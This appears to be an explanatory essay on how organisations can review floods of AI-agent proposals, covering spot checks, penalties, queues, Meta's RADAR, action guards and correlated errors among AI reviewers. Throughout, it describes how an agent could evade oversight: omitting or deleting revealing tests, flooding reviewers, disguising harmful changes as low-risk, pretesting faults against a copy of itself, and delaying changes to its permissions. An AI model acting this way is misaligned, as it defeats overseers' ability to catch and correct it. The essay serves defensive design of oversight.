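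The manuscripts took fewer resources to produce than research usually does. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* relays a report that nearly all of them came from one agent answering one prompt. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results lack a Lean proof and need expert readers. At a month per result, which would be quick for a major claim, one person would need 18 years to read them.

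By the next day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, as Techno-Science reports. Lean is very good at catching sign errors, and the developer's own confidence is a poor substitute for it. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had tried all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research-level questions. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI later said at least five answers were probably correct, but that experts had found a mistake in one it had been confident about. OpenAI plans to add more Lean proofs to the October collection, and a reader with limited time could sensibly wait for them before reading the manuscripts that don't have one yet.

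A correct proof can also be less important than its author claims, and Lean can't check for that. Scientific American describes a result by OpenAI's Astra model whose key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which made it less novel than it first appeared. Similarly, Lamb still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is correct but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has.

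Few companies can prove that a whole program is correct, but many already check narrower properties mechanically. In the translated version of Bun, Rust's compiler rules out many memory errors except in blocks marked "unsafe", where people must do part of the checking. Sumner counts about 27,000 such lines in a program of about 780,000. At her rate, the engineer could read the unsafe lines in about four days, compared with 122 for the whole program. The markings would show her where to start, though she would also have to read some of the surrounding code, and other kinds of faults could be anywhere.

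### Good work with no short justification

Reviewers who strictly require evidence they can check quickly will reject some sound proposals. An experienced engineer may be right that a design will cause trouble in two years without being able to prove it in 20 minutes. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts in general can justifiably be 90% confident of many things they couldn't demonstrate to a layperson step by step. Their confidence often rests on having seen many similar cases. An AI model may likewise have learned patterns that have no short explanation in human terms. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the related computational point that an argument that is short in a form AI systems can judge may be far too long to write out for people.

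The company shouldn't relax the rule every time an agent claims that its proposal is an exception, because an agent that wanted to hide something would make the same claim. It can sometimes ask for a different proposal instead. If nobody can show that a new method for calculating prices is right, the agent could run it beside the old one for a month without letting it set any prices, and report where the two give different results. Reviewers would then have a list of cases they can judge one at a time, instead of an argument that nobody can check. This approach works less well for rare events, which may not occur in a month, or for actions that the company can't rehearse.

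When no such substitute exists, the company has to either review the proposal at length or drop it. Over time, a company that always drops such proposals will favour work whose benefits are easy to demonstrate. An agent can easily show that a change makes a page load faster, but not that it will make the program easier to maintain. The company could reserve one long review each week for a proposal the engineer thinks is valuable but can't judge quickly, and count that time against the agent's allowance.

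### Evidence that leaves out what matters

A proposer that supplies its own evidence can choose evidence that makes its work look good. An agent that writes both a program and its tests may misunderstand the task the same way in both, so the tests pass even though the code is wrong. An agent that wants to hide a fault can leave out the tests that would reveal it. The engineer reviewing the work may then find that every test is valid and easy to run, but still learn nothing about the fault.

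The best protection is for someone other than the agent to decide what the evidence must cover, preferably before the agent starts. Bun's tests were convincing largely because they already existed. For a new feature, the engineer could write a short list of what the program must do and must never do, and the agent would have to supply a test for each item. Writing the list may take her less time than working out from the finished code what the agent thought she wanted. The AI monitor could also write tests from the same list without seeing the agent's code, though if it uses the same underlying model as the agent, they may overlook the same things.

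The company can measure how thorough the agent's tests are by inserting known faults into a copy of the program, one at a time. If the tests fail for 28 of 40 faults, they catch 70%. Computers can do almost all of this work, so it adds little to the review load. The engineer can also use the 12 missed faults to see which parts of the program need better tests. But the result applies only to faults like the inserted ones, and an agent that knew how the company chose them could write tests to catch exactly those.

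The agent also shouldn't be able to change the tests its code has to pass. If a pull request deletes or loosens a test, the company should treat that change as a separate proposal and have the engineer approve it first. Otherwise, she could spend two minutes confirming that every test passed without noticing that the agent had removed the one that would have failed.

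## What to do with proposals nobody has time to review

Reviewers may receive more proposals than they can check even with limits, charges and evidence rules in place. A limit may be too loose, or an open-source project may attract more contributors than expected. The organisation then has to decide which proposals to check and what to do with the rest.

### Spot checks

The easiest policy is to check a random sample and accept everything else. Suppose reviewers have time for 20 full checks, a full check always exposes a harmful proposal, and exactly one of the n proposals submitted is harmful. The chance of catching it is 20/n, which is 100% when n is 20 and 5% when n is 400. The proposer can therefore lower the chance of being caught by adding harmless proposals, without hiding the harmful one any better.

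In principle, a large enough penalty can make up for a small chance of being caught. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, analyse people who make false claims to get benefits or credit. In their model, a false claim is worth its payment minus the chance of an audit multiplied by the penalty. For a harmful proposal, this gives

B − (20/n)P

where B is what the proposer gains from it and P is everything it loses if caught, including that gain. The penalty deters the proposer only if P is at least nB/20, so it has to grow in proportion to the number of proposals. The table uses a harmful change worth $100,000 to an attacker.

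| Proposals submitted | Chance of catching the harmful one | Loss needed to deter it | Attacker's average result if the loss is fixed at $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | $100,000 | −$400,000 |
| 40 | 50% | $200,000 | −$150,000 |
| 100 | 20% | $500,000 | $0 |
| 400 | 5% | $2,000,000 | +$75,000 |

If reviewers check a fixed number of proposals and the penalty for a caught attack is also fixed, an attack that isn't worth trying among 40 proposals can be worth trying among 400, because it's less likely to be checked. Spot checks alone therefore encourage flooding. Checking a fixed percentage would keep the odds constant, but reviewers would need more hours as the number of proposals grew. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019), which models the auditing of security alerts, expresses this limit as a budget constraint. The chance of auditing an alert of each type, multiplied by the number of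 alerts of that type and summed over all types, can't exceed the audit budget.

Penalties can't keep growing either. Das and colleagues mention Chinese export-control fines of five to ten times the illicit turnover. With 20 checks, a loss of ten times the gain would stop deterring the attacker once there were more than 200 proposals. In *Audit Games* (2013), punishment also harms the defender, for example by creating a fearful environment. An open-source project that banned people for life over one bad contribution would probably lose many good contributors.

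It is also unclear what an AI agent would lose from a penalty. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, points out that agents, unlike people, don't fear losing their jobs or going to jail. Like a fee, a penalty may work only through the agent's operator.

The 20 checks may not be interchangeable. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for auditors who lack the expertise or authority to inspect certain targets. If reviewers who understand the login system can do only five of the 20 checks, and there are 100 changes to that system, a harmful change has a 5% chance of getting a competent check.

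Spot checks are much better at measuring average quality. If five of the 20 proposals in a random sample are faulty, roughly a quarter of the batch probably is too, whether it contains 400 proposals or 4,000. In that case, the organisation should stop accepting unread work. A clean sample is less informative, because even if 14% of the batch were faulty, a sample of 20 would have about a 5% chance of containing no faulty proposals.

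### Failing open or closed

Flooding helps a harmful proposal get through in these examples because unread proposals take effect. If the organisation holds them back, flooding no longer helps. Suppose there are 400 proposals, time for 20 checks, and a reviewer who catches four faults in five. The harmful proposal has a 96% chance of taking effect that day if unread proposals go through (the process fails open), and a 1% chance if they are held (it fails closed). If the harmful proposal is held, it may still get through when it is reviewed later, but its chance of passing a proper check is 20% with or without the flood.

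If no proposal takes effect without review, flooding the reviewers only delays changes. For most changes to a program, the delay is worth accepting, because the company's customers can wait another week for a new feature more easily than they can recover from a stolen database.

Delay is harmful when the proposal would stop harm that is already happening. If the example company's engineer checks 16 pull requests a day in order of arrival, a flood of 384 delays a repair queued behind them by 24 working days, and an attacker who knows about the flaw could exploit it throughout that time. Delay can also be the purpose of the flood, as it was for the Italian senator who filed millions of amendments. An agent might gain from holding up a change that would reduce its permissions, and failing closed would then help it do so.

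One answer is to reserve places for urgent work, as suggested earlier, so that reviewers can check the repair the same day or the next.

The company can also give each proposer a separate queue and take one proposal from each in turn. Suppose it can check 16 pull requests a day, nine people each submit one a day, and an agent submits 160 at once. In a single queue, anyone who submits just after the agent waits ten working days. With separate queues, the nine people get their checks the same day, and the agent gets the remaining seven checks. Its 160 pull requests take more than four weeks to clear, but the delay falls almost entirely on the agent. This works only if the company knows who the proposers are, because an agent with 50 accounts would have 50 queues.

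An institution could instead choose by lottery. Naito suggests lotteries or quotas when no reasonable charge would reduce submissions to the number reviewers can handle. Each submission would keep its arrival date for legal purposes, so a patent applicant who loses the draw still has priority over someone who files later. The draw should be among submitters rather than submissions, because otherwise a person who filed 100 submissions would have 100 chances to be chosen.

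If the flood continues, the company can suspend the proposer and set its whole queue aside. It should do this quickly for its own agent, since a mistaken suspension loses only a few days of output. Public institutions have to be more careful, because someone could take over another person's account, flood the reviewers from it, and get the owner suspended. The institution should therefore offer a fast appeal, and hold the suspended work unreviewed until it has investigated rather than reject it permanently.

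### A cap on reviewers' hours

Holding work back creates a growing queue, and managers will be tempted to clear it by asking reviewers to hurry. Naito would prevent this with a cap, K, on the total time reviewers spend in each period. A proposal counts as finished only after a check of the required depth, and whatever remains when the hours run out carries over. If Q is the review time the backlog still needs and A is the review time needed by newly admitted work, then

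Qₜ₊₁ = max(0, Qₜ + Aₜ − K)

Naito's example of a cap is 100 hours a week. Suppose a team starts the week with a backlog of 40 hours and admits another 130 hours of work. The reviewers work 100 hours and end the week with a backlog of 40 + 130 − 100 = 70 hours. A new proposal then waits about 0.7 weeks, because the average wait equals the backlog divided by the rate at which reviewers clear it. If the same amount arrives every week, the backlog is 340 hours after ten weeks and the wait is 3.4 weeks.

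The cap keeps the reviewers from working more than 100 hours in any of those weeks, however much work arrives, but it doesn't limit the backlog. To limit the backlog, the institution also has to control how much work it admits. If admitted work never exceeds the cap by more than 60 hours in total over any run of weeks, the backlog in this example can't rise above 100 hours.

The cap has to apply to the hours reviewers actually spend. If the team admits work estimated at 100 hours, promises to finish it that week and finds that it takes 20% longer, the reviewers must either work 120 hours or review less carefully. An institution that promises a decision within a fixed time therefore needs to admit less work than it estimates it can handle. Some institutions can't avoid such promises. Naito notes that international rules on intellectual property require patent procedures to avoid unwarranted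 delays, and an endless queue would breach those rules.

If demand keeps compounding, a team can hold its backlog steady only by turning away a growing share of proposals. If demand equals capacity today and grows by 30% a year while capacity stays the same, the team can admit 27% of proposals after five years and 7% after ten. In Naito's simulation, demand exceeded capacity within ten years even with limits on submissions. In the median case, 63% of demand was above capacity by then, compared with 82% when the institution only strengthened review. These figures depend on assumed growth rates. The advantage of a cap is that people outside the institution can see the queue and argue about it, which they can't do when reviewers skim proposals.

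### Sorting by risk

A team that doesn't have time to review everything can reduce the harm by spending its hours on the riskiest work. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that making a person read every line limits agents' output to what people can read. It recommends independent analysis, thorough tests and a gradual release for high-risk changes, and much less for low-risk changes to documentation.

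Meta already does this on a large scale. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the average change there doubled in length within a year while each developer submitted 51% more changes. If checking time grows with length, the review load per developer roughly tripled. Meta responded with RADAR, a system that approves some changes without a human review. Many of these come from an AI agent that follows runbooks, which are stored instructions for a particular kind of job. To merge automatically, such a change has to pass four stages:

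1. The runbook must have a good record over the past 60 days, with no production incidents (failures in the live product) and few changes that people reverted or rejected.
2. A model trained to predict production incidents must rank the change among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if the runbook has a strong record.
3. An AI reviewer must classify every part of the change as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
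4. The change then waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it.

A change that fails any of the first three stages goes to a human reviewer, so those stages fail closed. The fourth fails open, since the change merges if nobody looks at it. To prevent flooding, Meta also gives each runbook a daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes. Some changes written by people can go live at once and get their human review afterwards. This removes the wait but not the reviewers' work, and if they fall behind, the unread changes are already in use.

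RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that RADAR reviews as well as people do, because Meta chose these changes for their low risk. Adams and colleagues describe a setting of the risk model that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. At that setting, flagged changes would cause incidents 13.5 times as often as unflagged ones, no matter who reviewed them.

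A model that accurate would help the example company catch many more ordinary mistakes. Suppose the company's agent submits 160 pull requests a day, eight of them faulty, and the engineer checks 16. If she picks them at random, she catches an average of 0.64 faults. If the model picks the 16 it rates riskiest and they contain 60% of the faults, she catches an average of 3.84, six times as many.

The risk score would help much less against an agent that deliberately hides a fault, because the model was trained on past accidents. An agent that knows which changes look safe can put the harmful one among the 144 that nobody reads, and the chance that the engineer reviews it falls from 10% to zero. If she uses four of her 16 reviews for random checks, the chance is still below 3%. The company should therefore require a full review of changes to its most sensitive files, whatever their risk score.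 Meta has a similar rule that excludes code covered by financial-reporting law from automatic approval.

### How much to send to people

When an agent runs commands or deletes files as it works, its actions have to be reviewed individually, often within seconds. Many companies use a guard, a program that scores each proposed action and either allows it or escalates it to a person. Each escalation uses some of the reviewers' attention, so escalating more actions isn't necessarily safer.

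Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested such a guard on 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to include many hard cases. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. The guard scored the clear cases by fixed rules and used an AI model for the rest. To let no dangerous action through, it had to escalate nearly all the safe ones.

Turan also measured how far three reviewers agreed on what is risky, using an AI model to play a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. Their agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. This shows that a guard's results depend on whose idea of risk it follows, but it doesn't show how much human reviewers would disagree.

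The study's main result, that safety first rises and then falls as the guard escalates more, comes from a simulation that combined the guard's real scores with an imaginary reviewer. Turan assumed that this reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
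|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the same simulation, a guard that escalated fewer routine actions withstood a larger flood, though not an unlimited one.

Turan acknowledges that the rise and fall follows from the assumed fatigue and calls for a study with human reviewers. The assumption is reasonable, but a company should base its settings on its own seeded errors rather than these percentages.

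The simulated reviewer also has to answer every request, however tired she is. If a cap let her stop after 25, the remaining actions would wait. No dangerous action would then get through because of fatigue, even if the guard escalated everything, but the agent would be idle for much of the day. Whether to escalate everything or escalate less therefore depends partly on whether the process may block actions that nobody has reviewed.

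Brandwine's experience fits the assumption that reviewers get tired. He says people who have to approve agents' actions repeatedly do a good job at first, then an okay one, and soon a poor one. Amazon prefers what he calls end-to-end accountability, in which each agent has its own identity, logs record whom it acted for, and the person who deployed it answers for the damage. This gives people a reason to deploy agents carefully, but it doesn't stop a harmful action. Amazon also forbids destructive actions outright and limits each agent's permissions to its task, which does more to prevent harm. If an agent can't delete the customer database, nobody needs to review its request to do so. Brandwine admits that none of this is foolproof, and The Next Web gives no figures for how well it works.

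### Adding reviewers

Hiring more people clears a backlog if the load is stable but, as noted earlier, only postpones the overload if the load compounds. With a load that grows at a yearly rate g and a capacity that doesn't otherwise grow, multiplying capacity by κ buys

ln κ / ln(1 + g)

years. At 30% growth, this gives the 2.6 years mentioned earlier for doubling capacity (ln 2 / ln 1.3), and doubling it again buys only another 2.6. Even cutting the load by 95% for good buys only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth does more. If growth falls from 30% to 15%, the time remaining until overload nearly doubles, and if it falls to zero, the overload never comes. This is Naito's main reason for preferring limits on submissions to hiring.

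The result assumes that review capacity grows more slowly than the load, as it does when institutions have to train people. That assumption could fail with AI reviewers, because a company can run more copies whenever it has more to check. Suppose capacity is twice the load today. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity by 20%, the load catches up after 8.7 years. If both grow by 30%, it never does. A company can keep the two growing together for its own agent by paying about $3 for an AI review of every pull request the agent writes, so that the review budget rises with the output.

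Naito objects that an AI reviewer can be wrong too, so somebody has to check it, and that a person who must answer for the result can't honestly certify what only a machine has read. This objection is convincing for a patent examiner or a judge, but less so for a company that can accept some risk. Instead of rechecking every AI review, the company can plant errors, measure how often the AI reviewer misses them, and decide whether that rate is acceptable.

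But a monitor that reads every proposal still misses some faults. At the fault and detection rates used earlier, it misses 1.3 a day among 96 pull requests and 140 a day among 10,000. Naito gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications and halves its error rate through better screening, but still approves 50% more harmful ones.

A company could try to lower the miss rate by having several AI reviewers read each pull request. Two reviewers that each catch 72% would together catch 92% if their mistakes were unrelated, but AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that this tendency is stronger among models that share a developer or underlying design, and among more accurate models, so better reviewers may also share more of their mistakes.

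Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much this matters. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes a panel is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, no number of extra models could raise it above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent judges would have been expected to fail together on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

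The best single model did about as well as the whole panel on one set of questions and better on two others. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten models that compared pairs of answers. The panel was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, and differences in model family and prompt style didn't remove the shared errors. Neither study tested code review. Whether code has a bug is usually less a matter of opinion than what a sentence means, so the correlation between reviewers' errors could be quite different there.

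*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer to the example company's situation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 64 of the 150 errors. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4, from a different developer, together found 85 and missed the other 65. They would have found about 96 if their misses had been unrelated.

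Mixing models might help only because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, since the mixed pair wasn't clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Results also varied between runs: mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%. Song didn't check the automatic scoring by hand. Still, using a second model from another developer is a sensible default because it costs little more than running the first model twice.

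Shared blind spots matter most when the reviewer is the same model as the proposer. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study in which tests written by AI models mirrored the models' own errors and neglected the wider range of mistakes that people make. An agent that wanted to hide a fault could also check first whether a copy of itself noticed it. Running a thousand copies of the reviewer instead of one would let the company review a thousand times as many pull requests, but every copy would probably miss that fault.

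The instructions a reviewer receives can matter as much as the number of reviewers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted 145 errors in scientific papers. Two AI models found a small fraction of them when asked for an ordinary review, and about twice as many when a one-sentence instruction to verify the content was added. Both models are well behind today's best, but a company can repeat the test on its own monitor in an afternoon before paying for a second monitor.
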